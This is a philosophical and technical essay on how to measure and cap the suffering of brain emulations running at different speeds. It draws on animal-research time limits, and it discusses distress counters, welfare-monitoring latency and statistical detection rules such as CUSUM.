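Mogensen does not claim to have ruled out every possible theory, and calls his paper a challenge. In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis for a master's degree in bioethics, the author takes it up. If one train of thought speeds up, your mind races. If the processes that do your perceiving speed up too, the world goes into slow motion. The author suggests that these processes are the subject to whom the pain happens, and that we should add up pain over the amount of subject instead of over seconds. For an emulation this gives

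total badness = ∫ b(t) k(t) dt

where b(t) is how bad the pain is at clock time t, and k(t) is the speed ratio at that moment. If the pain is steady, the result is b times the emulated time.

When the author put this to Mogensen, he questioned why we should identify ourselves with our thoughts and not with our feelings. If the subject is the stream of feeling itself, the speed of thought no longer has a special role. The thesis doesn't fully answer this objection. Its author concedes that much of the case rests on an intuition too strong to give up, that one second of agony is better than half a second stretched into a million subjective years.

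### Copies of Simone

Mogensen says that many people are confident that subjective time is the right measure because of a thought experiment about digital copies. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone, from her birth to her death. People then use the recording to simulate her whole life several times, with the same computations each time. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but every run feels the same to her. It seems to follow that Simone does equally well in all of them, at least as far as her experiences go, and that clock time is irrelevant.

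One could defend that step with the principle that two experiences are equally good or bad if what it's like to have them is exactly the same. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) states this principle most plainly. Mogensen asks how we should compare the runs. Half an hour after the start, the fast Simone may be middle-aged while the slow one is a newborn, and their experiences are clearly different. The runs match only if we compare them at the same stage of Simone's life, and insisting on that comparison already assumes that subjective time is the right measure.

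A defender can't just say that any one-to-one matching is enough, because that would make a longer pain no worse than a shorter one. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a steady pain for one second, and compares it with the same mind feeling the same pain for two. Each moment of the short pain has an exact counterpart in the long one, yet the long one is surely worse. Lee relies on this same matching and gives up the idea that the longer pain contains more suffering, while Mogensen keeps that idea and rejects the principle.

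The other defence is that Simone's copies run the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, goes through a sequence of states, but the model doesn't specify how long each state lasts. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the time it takes should make no difference. Mogensen answers that the model leaves time out because it is abstract. Experience does take time, so the model is incomplete, and its omission of time doesn't show that time is unimportant.

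These replies defeat the two arguments, but they don't show that the slow Simone suffers more than the fast one. The example of the one-second pain doesn't refute the principle of subjective rate of time either. In an ordinary brain, two seconds of pain contain about twice as much neural activity as one, so someone who counts emulated time will also say that the longer pain is worse.

### The same events at two speeds

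A better argument for emulated time, which relies on neither matching moments nor Turing machines, compares two brains that go through the same physical events in the same order, one twice as fast as the other. In the faster brain, signals travel at double the speed and neurons fire at half the interval. If one brain registers the pain, dreads the next minute or forms the wish to cry out, the other does too at the same point in the sequence. It is hard to see what could make either brain worse off than the other.

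Lee asks readers to imagine choosing between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain. Before one of them, someone will double the speed of all the processing in the reader's brain, so that the hour will be just like two ordinary hours. Lee expects any sensible person to choose the session at normal speed, even though his own theory gives no clear basis for that preference.

Mogensen's complaint about timeless models is weaker here, because the description includes the speed of each brain. The question is why speed should matter. Someone who measures suffering in clock time has to say that the slower brain has twice as much pain because it spends twice as long in each painful state. It would follow that a doctor could halve a patient's suffering by making the whole brain run twice as fast, even though the patient would go through every moment of it just the same.

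Slow digital runs cause a further problem for clock time. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) repeat a question Shiller had asked earlier. If someone pauses a computation mid-experience for a thousand years, does the experience last a thousand years, or does the subject feel nothing in between? They leave the question open, but the natural answer is that the subject feels nothing during the pause, since nothing is happening.

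In an emulation running at one-thirtieth of real time, each step of 0.1 emulated milliseconds takes 3 milliseconds of clock time. One computer might work on the step for the whole 3 milliseconds, while a faster one might finish in 0.1 milliseconds and wait for the other 2.9. If pain stops during pauses, ten emulated minutes of pain last five clock hours on the first computer but only ten clock minutes on the second, although the emulation goes through identical states on both. It would be very strange if the amount of suffering depended on whether the processor was busy or waiting.

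Someone who favours clock time could say that the pain continues during the waits between computational steps. In discussing frames, Mogensen mentions that consciousness might work like a liquid-crystal screen, which holds each picture until the next one arrives. But if an emulation remains in agony between steps, it might also remain in agony through a weekend's pause, and an automatic pause would then prolong the suffering it was supposed to end. Avoiding this would require a limit on how long a wait can be before the pain stops, and any limit looks arbitrary. The problem doesn't arise for analogue chips like BrainScaleS, because their circuits never wait between steps.

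One difficulty with measuring suffering in emulated time is that a pain never becomes too brief in clock time to matter, however fast the computer runs. In *Timeless flow of consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Alexander Pruss imagines an extreme case that no overseer will face, because it requires a computer made of perfectly rigid, perfectly meshing gears, and no actual gears are perfectly rigid. Motion would pass through such gears instantly, so one turn of a crank could carry out all the computations of a lifetime at once. Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or many years of experience can pass in no real time at all.

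In another post, Pruss compares experience to a ticking clock and suggests that a painful tick might be equally bad however long it lasts. In a similar comparison from the bioethics thesis, a brain running at half speed takes twice as long to process a given amount of a hormone but does not process twice as much. Both comparisons suggest measuring suffering by counting events instead of seconds. These must be events in the simulated brain, not processor operations, because otherwise shortening the simulation's time steps from 1 millisecond to 0.1 milliseconds would multiply the measured suffering by ten. It is also unclear whether an event should count again when staff replay it from a checkpoint.

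On balance, the argument from identical events favours emulated time, but it covers only some cases. A bee and a human don't go through the same events at different speeds, so we can't use the argument to decide whose minute of pain is worse. It also doesn't fully cover an emulation that watches the real world through a camera, because a brain that sees mugs fall in slow motion is not having the same experiences as the original. The argument applies best to an emulation in a virtual environment that runs at the same speed as its brain. This kind of emulation is also the most likely to run very fast.

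### Limits for someone who is unsure

An overseer has to set a limit without knowing which view is right. One approach is to weight each answer by its probability. Let p be the overseer's credence, or degree of confidence, that emulated time is the right measure, with the remaining 1 − p going to clock time. If a pain lasts for an emulated time E, its clock time is E/k, and

expected duration = pE + (1 − p)E/k

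The table applies this to ten emulated minutes of pain. The figures are illustrative, and k = 20 is close to the fastest speeds for the square-millimetre cortex model.

| Credence in emulated time (p) | k = 1,000 | k = 20 | k = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 50% | 5 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |
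| 10% | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 4 hours 31 minutes |
| 1% | 6.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 4 hours 57 minutes |
| 0% | 0.6 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 hours |

In a fast run, emulated time accounts for most of the expected duration of suffering, even if the overseer thinks it is probably the wrong measure. If p is the probability that emulated time is the right measure, then at k = 1,000 it contributes more than clock time when p exceeds 1/(k + 1), or about 0.1%. Someone persuaded by Mogensen to prefer clock time might still give emulated time a 10% chance of being right. For that person, a night of unbroken distress that lasts sixteen hours by the clock has an expected duration of about 67 days at that speed.

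The result reverses when an emulation runs slower than real time. At one-thirtieth of real time, clock time contributes more to the expected suffering unless p, the probability that emulated time is the right measure, is above about 97%. An overseer who is 90% sure that emulated time is the right measure should still count ten emulated minutes of pain as 39 minutes, because there is a 10% chance that clock time is the right measure, and the pain lasts five hours in clock time.

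The calculation depends on a disputed assumption, that we can put the two views on one scale and add them up. The formula assumes that a minute of pain in an ordinary human brain is equally bad on both views, which seems reasonable because they give the same duration at k = 1. With p at 50%, a clock minute of pain in an emulation at k = 1,000 is then on average about 500 times as bad as the human's minute. But we could instead assume that the emulation's clock minute is equally bad on both views. The human's minute is then just as bad as the emulation's on the clock-time view and a thousandth as bad on the emulated-time view, or about half as bad on average. The same credences then make the emulation's pain only about twice as bad as the human's.

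Human pain is the better fixed point because it is the only pain we know at first hand and both views start from it. But this is a choice, and the conclusion that emulated time dominates at low p depends on it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a related problem, which is how to compare how strongly different beings want things. The usual mathematics of preference sets no common unit, so anyone comparing them has to add one, and some proposals do this by giving each being equal influence. If we gave rival moral views equal influence in the same way, emulated time could no longer dominate just because its numbers are larger.

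An overseer can avoid the problem by limiting time in distress in both emulated and clock time, and halting the run when it reaches either limit. This needs no value for p and no common scale. If both limits were ten minutes, a run at k = 1,000 would reach the emulated limit after 0.6 seconds, and a run at one-thirtieth of real time would reach the clock limit after 20 emulated seconds. Someone who is sure that emulated time is the right measure will find the second halt far too early, and on a machine as expensive as Fugaku the delay could be costly. A laboratory that thinks clock time is less likely to be the right measure could set the clock limit higher. The clock counter should stop whenever the run does. This assumes that a halted emulation feels nothing, and pausing would not protect it if that assumption were false.

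## Caps on time in distress and how to set them

A ten-minute limit on distress could mean ten minutes without a break or ten minutes in total. An emulated mouse that spends nine minutes of every ten in pain will never reach a limit on unbroken distress, but it will reach a limit on total distress one minute into its second episode. Neither limit will stop the run if the mouse suffers in a way that the distress markers miss.

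### Three caps

A run needs three separate caps. An episode cap limits how long a single episode of distress may last, and catches sudden failures such as a virtual hot plate that doesn't switch off. A total cap limits the combined distress from all episodes in the run. A run-length cap limits how much emulated time may pass before the run pauses, regardless of the distress markers.

No rule in force sets any of these caps for emulations, but some animal rules already take into account both how long suffering lasts and how often it is repeated. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010) requires anyone grading an experiment's severity to consider its duration, frequency and cumulative suffering. West Virginia University's *Forced Swim Test* comes closer to a formula. The rule covers experiments in which researchers put a rat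 or mouse in water it can't escape. If an animal goes through this for 20 minutes or more, twice in its life, the experiment moves into Category E, the American category for pain or distress without relief.

The run-length cap is the last line of defence because it doesn't depend on a marker. Suppose the marker is on for only a fraction s of the time that the emulation is in distress. A total cap of D then lets through D/s of real distress, so if s is 25%, a one-hour cap allows four hours. If researchers designed the marker to detect injury and the mouse is lonely, s may be zero. The episode and total counters then never move, and only a run-length cap, R, limits the harm:

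real distress ≤ the smaller of D/s and R

If R is set at 30 emulated days, a run at k = 1,000 will pause after 43 minutes of clock time. Without this limit, an emulation left running overnight for sixteen hours could spend nearly two subjective years in distress that no marker detected.

The disadvantage of a run-length cap is that it also stops runs in which nothing is wrong. For an emulated mouse this causes only a delay, but a human emulation may object. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, George Dvorsky proposes that human emulations should have a right not to be shut down against their will. A pause with a saved state is much milder than deletion, but the emulated person still loses touch with the outside world during it, and the run may never resume. A laboratory could reasonably let a consenting human emulation extend its own run-length cap,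 as long as the distress caps stay in place.

### Counting emulated time

The simulator can apply all three caps with four counters. Let Δ be the emulated time in one step, and G the length of calm that ends an episode. After every step, the program does the following:

1. Add Δ to the run length.
2. If the marker is on, add Δ to the total and to the current episode, and set the gap to zero.
3. If the marker is off, add Δ to the gap. If the gap has reached G, set the current episode to zero.
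4. If the run length, the total or the current episode has reached its cap, halt before the next step.

Computing a distress marker after every step might slow the simulation badly. The program could instead check the marker once per emulated second, which is every 10,000 steps if each lasts 0.1 milliseconds, and add a full second to the distress total each time it finds distress. The halt would then come at most about one emulated second late at any speed.

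A timer that runs on clock time can't reliably cap subjective time in distress, because the emulation's speed can change. A 0.6-second timeout allows ten emulated minutes at k = 1,000, but if staff move the emulation to another computer, the same timeout will stop the run after 100 emulated minutes if the computer is ten times as fast, or after one if it is ten times slower. Such changes could be routine, since an emulation's speed depends on its computer and its share of processor time, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation* explains.

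Setting the timer for the highest possible speed would be safe but very wasteful. With the fly-brain model on Loihi 2 chips, a timer that was safe for the quiet network would have stopped the busy one after less than a hundredth of its allowance. Overseers who are unsure which measure matters can add a second limit in clock time, but it can't replace the step counter.

### Gaps and copies

A marker will sometimes drop out briefly while the distress continues. If a pain lasts half an hour but its marker drops out for a tenth of a second every nine minutes, a counter that resets at every dropout will never reach ten minutes. If the counter resets only after the marker has been absent for a time G, set at one minute, it keeps its total through the dropouts and halts the run once the marker has been present for ten minutes in all.

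The best value of G depends on how long recovery takes. The European Union directive requires proof that an animal's health and wellbeing have been fully restored before researchers use it in a second experiment. By analogy, an episode should end when the emulation has recovered, not when the marker first turns off. *Deferiprone ameliorates cisplatin induced peripheral neurotoxicity via ferritinophagy adjustment*, a study of nerve damage in rats, left 30 minutes between two heat tests on the same animal. That might be a reasonable first value for brief pains, though an animal could take much longer to recover from hours of fear. A longer G makes the episode cap stricter, and if G is as long as the run, the episode cap works like a total cap.

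A cap on each copy's time in distress doesn't limit the total across all copies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that exact copying is one of the most basic features of software, and quick if the hardware is available. If each of 1,000 copies may spend one hour in distress, the experiment may contain 1,000 hours of distress, or about 42 days. If the copies run at the same time at k = 1,000, all of it could happen within 3.6 seconds of real time.

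One solution is a pooled cap on the distress of all the copies. If all 1,000 were in distress at once, a one-hour cap would run out after 3.6 emulated seconds. But one badly affected copy could use up the whole hour and stop 999 healthy ones. Animal research limits the number of subjects separately from what each may suffer, and a laboratory could do the same by fixing both the number of copies and the cap for each. The product of the two is the most distress the run could cause, and a reviewer can judge it before the run starts. A pooled cap is still useful as an alarm, because distress in many copies at once suggests a fault that they share.

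A new copy should inherit its original's counters. If staff copy an emulation after 40 minutes of distress, both versions have been through those 40 minutes, so each should have only 20 left under a one-hour cap. The pooled total should count the shared 40 minutes once, because they happened once, and then add each copy's later distress. Counting the copies separately is simpler and safer because they usually begin to differ as soon as their inputs do, although someone might argue that two identical runs contain no more suffering than one. Whether a rollback should turn the counters back is a separate question.

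### Cut-off times in heat tests

The counters need limits, and animal laboratories already use time limits in two common tests of painkillers. In the hot-plate test, a researcher puts a mouse or rat on a metal plate at about 55°C and times how long it takes to lick a paw or jump. In the tail-flick test, the researcher heats the tail and times how long the animal takes to pull it away. The test normally ends when the animal responds. If it doesn't respond, the researcher stops the test at a cut-off time to protect it.

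The *Hot Plate Test*, a standard procedure at the University of California, San Francisco, has a cut-off of 30 seconds. Other laboratories use quite different cut-offs at about the same temperature. *Effects of acute cannabidiol on behavior and the endocannabinoid system* used 15 seconds for mice, and *Modulation of Pain Sensitivity by Chronic Consumption of Highly Palatable Food* used 60 seconds for rats, both to prevent tissue damage. *Berberine Alleviate Cisplatin-Induced Peripheral Neuropathy by Modulating Inflammation Signal via TRPV1* also used 60 seconds, for mice, but the stated purpose of the limit was to prevent pain in the soles of their feet.

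Tissue damage is a poor basis for a cap on an emulation, because a virtual paw may have no tissue to burn, or staff may be able to restore it from a saved copy. Without the risk of a burn, most of these studies give no reason to stop at 30 seconds or at any other point. The cut-offs also don't show how much pain the researchers think an animal should bear, because an animal that stays on the plate until the cut-off may have had a strong painkiller and feel very little.

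Two features of the tests do carry over to emulations. First, the animal's own response ends the heat. Similarly, the simulator could switch off a stimulus at the next step after an emulation tries to escape. Second, researchers can set the cut-off in relation to the normal response time. In *Decursinol-mediated antinociception and anti-allodynia in acute and neuropathic pain models*, researchers adjusted the heat so that untreated mice moved their tails after about 3 to 4 seconds, and set the cut-off at 10 seconds, roughly three times as long.

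That study also shows how an experiment can yield a useful result even if some animals never respond. It measures a drug's effect as

effect (%) = 100 × (time after drug − time before drug) / (cut-off − time before drug)

An animal that reaches the cut-off scores 100%. If a mouse responds after 4 seconds without the drug and 7 seconds with it, the effect is 50% with a 10-second cut-off but about 12% with a 30-second one. Researchers therefore have to fix the cut-off in advance and keep it, and an automatic cap suits this requirement well.

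A live animal's brain runs in real time (k = 1), so a cut-off set in seconds for the animal is the same number of seconds in emulated time. The table converts UCSF's 30-second cut-off into clock time, only as an illustration, and shows how much extra emulated time passes if the halt comes one clock second late.

| Speed ratio (k) | Clock time until the cut-off | Extra emulated time from a one-second delay |
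|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 1 second |
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3 milliseconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |

The simulator itself has to count the time in distress, with the cut-off at 300,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 30 subjective seconds, at every speed. At 100 times real time, those 30 seconds pass in 0.3 seconds, so a person would barely have time to react, let alone decide. At 10,000 times real time, a separate program that checked the run once a second could miss the cut-off by hours of subjective time.

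### Time limits in the forced swim test

The forced swim test lasts longer and causes more fear or stress than pain. Researchers time how long the animal floats without moving, and antidepressants tend to shorten that time. In *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023), the Animals in Science Committee, which advises the British government, reviewed 18 project licences that allowed the test. Most of the tests on mice had a limit of six minutes, and the longest limit for rats was 15 minutes. One licence gave two minutes or less as a typical time for mice.

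These limits depend largely on what researchers want to measure. The committee explains that two minutes may be enough to study the body's response to stress, but a stable measure of floating usually takes longer. UCSF allows mice up to eight minutes and generally excludes the first two from analysis, because nearly all mice swim continuously at the start. The NSW Animal Research Review Panel's *ARRP Guideline 30 The forced swim test in rats and mice* describes the original version of the test, in which the animal spends 15 minutes in the water and another five or six minutes the next day.

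Animals in the swimming test can also get dangerously cold. This matters to an emulation only if its virtual body has a temperature, and staff could then switch the cooling off. Exhaustion is harder to dismiss, because a faithful emulation might feel exhausted without any muscles to tire. British guidance classes the test as moderate in severity, but as severe if the animal has to swim until it is exhausted.

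The committee's method of choosing a limit is more useful than the limits of six, eight and 15 minutes, none of which measures how much fear is acceptable. The committee recommends that applicants justify both the typical and the maximum swim time, and cut them to the minimum that still gives a reliable result. The minister responsible accepted this in *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom* (2024) and told the regulator to require the justification in licence applications. He also said that he aimed to eliminate the test. An emulation laboratory could do the same by stating how much distress its research question requires and why less would not be enough.

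### The European limit on severe suffering

European law sets a limit that doesn't depend on an experiment's purpose. Article 15 of the European Union directive, which covers live animals, bars any procedure causing severe pain or distress that is likely to last a long time and "cannot be ameliorated". The preamble says there should be an upper limit to what animals go through in science.

*The Upper Limits of Pain and Suffering in Animal Research* (2015) notes that human research often has such limits, whereas in animal research investigators, institutions, inspectors or ethics committees usually decide. The paper calls the directive promising but in need of revision, and warns that without better standards, questionable research may continue to be justified by loose and biased weighing of risks and benefits.

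The directive combines intensity and duration when it grades procedures:

| Intensity | Short-term | Long-lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | Moderate |
| Moderate | Moderate | Severe |
| Severe | Severe | Severe, and barred if nothing can ease it |

It doesn't attach a number of hours to "long-lasting", but its examples give some idea. Keeping an animal in a metabolic cage, a small cage for collecting urine and droppings, is rated mild if it lasts less than 24 hours, moderate if it lasts up to five days with moderate restriction of movement, and severe if movement is severely restricted over a prolonged period. Another example counts the after-effects of radiation as short-lived if they last less than five days. At k = 1,000, five emulated days take just over seven minutes of clock time.

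The grading suggests shorter caps for more intense distress. This requires markers that measure intensity, which is harder than detecting distress. If the markers can't measure intensity, the cautious choice is to apply the cap for severe distress to all the distress they detect.

The directive's phrase "cannot be ameliorated" is hard to apply to emulations because staff can always pause them. It is more sensible to require relief while the experiment continues than to count a pause as relief. An emulation in severe distress would then need a painkiller or a change in its surroundings, and the possibility of a later pause wouldn't be enough. If it were enough, a laboratory might claim that an emulation's distress can always be eased and that the ban never applies. Staff can nearly always end an animal's suffering by killing it, and the directive would have little effect if that counted as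 easing it.

The directive's exception would also work badly at high speed. A member state can provisionally allow a barred procedure for exceptional scientific reasons. It must tell the European Commission immediately, and the Commission then has 30 days to refer the matter to a committee, which may lead to withdrawal of the permission. Thirty days at k = 1,000 is 82 emulated years, so any exception for a fast emulation would need approval before the run starts.

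### When duration itself does harm

Some conditions that are harmless for an hour become terrible if they last a year. The European Union directive rates short-term solitary caging of sociable rats or mice as mild, but prolonged complete isolation of social species, such as dogs and monkeys, as severe. An emulation could become isolated unintentionally, just because it runs fast.

At k = 1,000, an emulation waits about 17 subjective minutes for a reply that takes one second to arrive from outside. A sentence spoken in four seconds lasts more than an hour for the emulation, and an email answered in an hour keeps it waiting nearly six weeks. Virtual worlds might also be too boring and need enriching, a possibility raised in Gizmodo's account of a talk by Sandberg.

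Other emulations at the same speed could keep it company if they ran nearby. Distance matters because signals can't travel faster than light, which takes 2/15 of a second to go around the Earth, according to *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. A question and answer between opposite sides of the planet would therefore take at least two emulated minutes at k = 1,000, and a day and a half at k = 1,000,000.

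Studies of isolated people give only limited guidance on when to stop such a run. A prisoner in solitary confinement suffers from confinement and punishment as well as loneliness, and may have been unwell beforehand. An emulation might have friends in its virtual world and miss only the people outside. Treating a number of days from prison research as a safe limit would therefore be a mistake. The animal grading does support a shorter cap on run length for an emulation of a social species running alone.

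Sandberg has asked whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact properly with the rest of society. In a passage from his 2014 paper, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Random Rights Are Bad*, he argues that emulated people need access to real-time interaction because human rights typically depend on dealings with other people and institutions. Contact within a virtual community would not be enough, because the physical world controls the virtual one and an emulation can't protect its interests if it can't talk to the people who own its computer.

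Hanson, who writes the blog, replies there that such rights remove options. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so requiring a very slow one to run in real time could raise its cost a thousandfold, and fewer such emulations would then exist. He also thinks Sandberg's reasoning would support forbidding people to live in remote places or refuse a smartphone. A commenter objected that the reasoning only rules out forcing people to live there.

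A right that an emulation can waive avoids most of Hanson's objection, and Hanson accepts that there are good reasons to stop emulations being forced into lives they didn't choose. The difficult cases are emulations that can't choose freely. An emulated mouse can't waive anything, and a human emulation whose laboratory controls its computer may be unable to refuse.

In ordinary conversation, the simulator can pause the emulation while it waits for a reply, so that the answer seems to arrive at once, or slow it to real time (k = 1) until the conversation ends. Neither method works well if the emulation shares a virtual world with others who want to keep going at full speed.

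### Whether a cap permits suffering up to the limit

People may treat a ten-minute cap as permission to cause ten minutes of distress, since they do compare themselves with limits. The University of Bristol's *Animals in Science Committee review of the forced swim test*, a response to the British review, notes that the university's swim times are typically six minutes, less than the maximum that the review reported for rats. The comparison is correct, but it is no evidence that six minutes are necessary.

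The European Union directive addresses the objection with separate duties that apply below the limit. Researchers must choose the procedure that causes the least suffering among those likely to give satisfactory results, and normally use anaesthetics or painkillers. They must act to minimise the animal's suffering as soon as the experiment has achieved its purpose, even if the suffering is far below the upper limit. A duty to minimise suffering can also exist without a cap. *The Upper Limits of Pain and Suffering in Animal Research* cites the Australian code, which sets no upper limit but consistently requires researchers to minimise pain and distress. That duty alone would be too weak for a fast emulation, because the person responsible may be asleep while the emulation experiences years of distress.

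The objection applies more strongly to some time limits than to others. In the forced swim test, the time limit is usually also the planned length of the test, so most animals reach it. In the tail-flick test, an untreated mouse moves its tail after 3 or 4 seconds, well before the 10-second cut-off. Caps on emulations should be more like the tail-flick cut-off.

Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 20 heat tests on an emulated mouse and expects about 4 seconds of distress in each, or 80 seconds in all. It might cap distress at 10 seconds per episode and 120 seconds in total. These numbers are only illustrative, and a drug that delayed the mouse's response without relieving its pain would need different caps. A run that reaches 120 seconds has probably gone wrong. If runs repeatedly reach that cap, the laboratory has either misjudged the experiment or started to treat the cap as time it is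 entitled to use, and it should have to justify the distress again before the next run.

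## Automatic pause triggers

A cap on time in distress allows some distress before it stops the run. In *Digital suffering*, Saad and Bradley (2022) set the stricter aim of preventing digital minds from suffering at all. They call their proposed strategy Access Monitor Prevent. It is not a rule in force.

### Access Monitor Prevent

Developers first work out which experiences go with which of a system's functional states, meaning what its parts are doing and how they affect one another (access). They then watch those states while the system runs (monitor) and keep it out of the ones that mark suffering in humans (prevent). Without access, monitoring and prevention would be guesswork, because nobody can tell what a program feels by looking at its circuits.

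Access relies on the dancing-qualia argument, which Saad and Bradley adapt from the philosopher David Chalmers. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Suppose a woman looks at a red apple while surgeons replace her neurons, a few at a time, with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until her whole brain is silicon. If she now had a very different experience, say of green, some step must have changed the colour, and the surgeons can keep every step smaller than a tenth of the brain. They could leave both the neurons and the chips from that step in place and switch between them. Her experience would then switch, or "dance", between red and green, but because the chips and the neurons do the same work, she would keep saying that she saw an ordinary red apple.

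Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. They conclude that the silicon brain, if it is conscious at all, has experiences much like hers. A sceptic could reply that her words prove nothing, because the chips would make her say them whatever she saw. Saad and Bradley answer that if a brain could work just like ours and be so wrong about its own experience, it would be a lucky coincidence that evolution gave us minds that get theirs right. This argument makes the sceptic's view look odd but doesn't refute it.

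The argument is narrower than functionalism. It covers only systems that a gradual series of replacements could connect to a normal human. The laws of nature must allow the replacements, but nobody has to carry them out. An antimatter copy of a brain is excluded because antimatter and ordinary neurons would destroy each other on contact.

Emulations are good candidates because they are designed to copy the organisation of a brain. If a gradual series connects an emulation to a human, what neuroscientists learn about the signs of suffering in human brains should also apply to the emulation. A system produced by machine learning would almost certainly fail the test, and the strategy forbids creating advanced systems that fail.

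Saad and Bradley admit that this is hard to put into practice. Engineers would have to show in theory that the series exists, because building the systems along the way would create the minds whose safety is in doubt. Neuroscientists have no full list of the signs of suffering. The strategy also excludes emulations with altered pain systems or extra abilities unless someone relaxes the test, and developers are less likely to adopt a strategy that forbids so much.

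The test starts from humans because we know what human experience is like. Saad and Bradley leave animals to later research, so their argument doesn't yet cover an emulated mouse, which laboratories will probably build long before an emulated human.

The dancing-qualia argument also doesn't cover changes in speed. A chip that ran a thousand times faster than the neurons around it couldn't do the work of the neuron it replaced, so the series of replacements ends with a silicon brain that runs in real time. Reaching k = 1,000 then requires speeding up the whole brain at once. The markers should still hold after that change if two brains that go through the same events at different speeds suffer equally, but the argument doesn't establish that they do. Prevention also gets harder as k rises, because the monitor has less clock time to detect trouble and act.

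### Monitors outside and inside the loop

The simplest monitor is a separate program that receives a copy of the emulation's activity, computes the distress marker and sends a halt signal when necessary. The emulation keeps running in the meantime, so it experiences distress for k times the delay between the start of distress and the halt, just as unreviewed time is k times the review delay.

Suppose it takes 20 milliseconds to copy the activity out of the machine, 20 to compute the marker and 10 to stop every processor. In those 50 milliseconds, the emulation runs for one emulated second at k = 20, 50 seconds at k = 1,000 and more than eight minutes at k = 10,000. At k = 1,000, an emulated mouse on a virtual hot plate would pass the 30-second cut-off that UCSF uses for live animals before the pause took effect.

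A monitor inside the loop avoids this by making the emulation wait. The simulator runs one block of steps, then stops until the monitor has cleared it. If the marker recognises distress in any block that contains it, no more than one block of distress can pass, whatever the speed of the computer. The cost is a slower run. If a block covers B seconds of emulated time and each check takes c seconds of clock time, the speed ratio falls from k to

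k′ = B / (B/k + c)

The table shows the result, as an illustration, for an emulation that would run at k = 1,000 without checks.

| Emulated time per block | k′ with a 1 ms check | k′ with a 50 ms check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 91 | 2 |
| 1 second | 500 | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 909 | 167 |
| 1 minute | 984 | 545 |

A faster computer can't raise the emulation's overall speed, k′, above B/c, the block length divided by the check time. With one-second blocks and a 50-millisecond check, the emulation can't run faster than 20 times real time, so a laboratory that wants more speed has to accept longer blocks or build a faster monitor.

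A compromise is to let the simulator work one block ahead. The monitor checks the first block while the second runs, and the third can't begin until the first has passed. The emulation may then be in distress for up to two blocks before it is paused, but the run loses no time if each check takes no longer than a block takes to run. With blocks of one emulated second and a one-millisecond check, the emulation could keep its full speed of k = 1,000 and suffer for at most two emulated seconds. This seems the best arrangement for most fast runs, as long as copying the data out doesn't slow the simulation.

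Monitoring can slow an emulation on present hardware. To find out which neurons had fired in their fly-brain model, Wang and colleagues used spike counters on the ordinary processor cores built into each Loihi 2 chip. The network has to synchronise with those cores to report a spike, which slowed it significantly, so the published speeds, including 19 times real time in the sugar test, were measured without the counters. There was a way to send spikes out without making the network wait, but it was not yet generally available.

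The counters also lose information as the brain gets busier. Each chip has 992 of them for about 11,500 neurons, so Wang and colleagues had each group of neurons on a core share one counter. When two neurons in a group fire in the same step, the counter adds both to its total but records the identity of only the last. In the quiet sugar test, this lost less than 0.1% of the spikes. If all the neurons fired at random 40 times a second, the counters would lose about 17% of the identities with steps of 0.1 milliseconds and 75% with steps of 1 millisecond, by a rough calculation. A marker that needs only the total number of spikes would still work, but one that depends on which neurons are firing, as a marker of pain probably would, might fail when the brain was most active.

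### Telling distress from noise

Any marker of distress will sometimes be wrong. A reading is positive when a measurement, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real distress. The program therefore needs a rule for how many positive readings justify a pause.

One such rule is a persistence window, which halts the run only after the marker has stayed on for a set number of readings in a row. A single negative reading starts the count again. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, forgets less. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for detecting faults in factory production. It keeps a running score S, and after each reading sets

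new S = the larger of 0 and S + log(p₁/p₀)

where p₁ is the probability of that reading during distress and p₀ its probability during calm. The run halts when S reaches a limit h. Readings typical of distress raise the score and readings typical of calm lower it, but one calm reading doesn't wipe out the evidence so far.

A marker might give one reading per emulated second, with positive readings in 80% of the seconds when the emulation is in distress and 20% of the seconds when it is calm. A positive reading is then four times as likely in distress as in calm, and the reverse is true of a negative reading. Both readings therefore change the score by the same amount, so the program can add a point for each positive reading and subtract one for each negative. The average waiting times below assume that the readings are independent of one another.

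| Rule for halting | Time to a false alarm (emulated) | The same at k = 1,000 (clock) | Delay once distress begins (emulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First positive reading | 5 seconds | 5 milliseconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 5 positives in a row | 65 minutes | 3.9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 positives in a row | 141 days | 3.4 hours | 42 seconds |
| CUSUM, limit of 6 points | 2.5 hours | 9.1 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
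| CUSUM, limit of 12 points | 431 days | 10.4 hours | 19 seconds |

CUSUM with a limit of 12 detects distress in less than half the time taken by a rule that requires ten positives in a row, and gives a third as many false alarms. Each further point on the limit adds less than two seconds to the delay and makes false alarms about four times rarer. A slightly longer delay is usually worth accepting, especially when someone has to review every halt. False alarms matter more at high speed, because a rule that gives a false alarm once in 65 emulated minutes can stop a run every four seconds of real time.

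Mild distress takes much longer to detect. If the marker came on only 40% of the time, CUSUM with a limit of 12 would take about half an hour on average, and a rule requiring ten positives in a row would take more than four hours. Real readings also aren't independent. A mouse that runs hard for a minute may set off the marker for the whole minute, and then false alarms will be far more common than in the table. A laboratory would have to measure the rates on the emulation itself.

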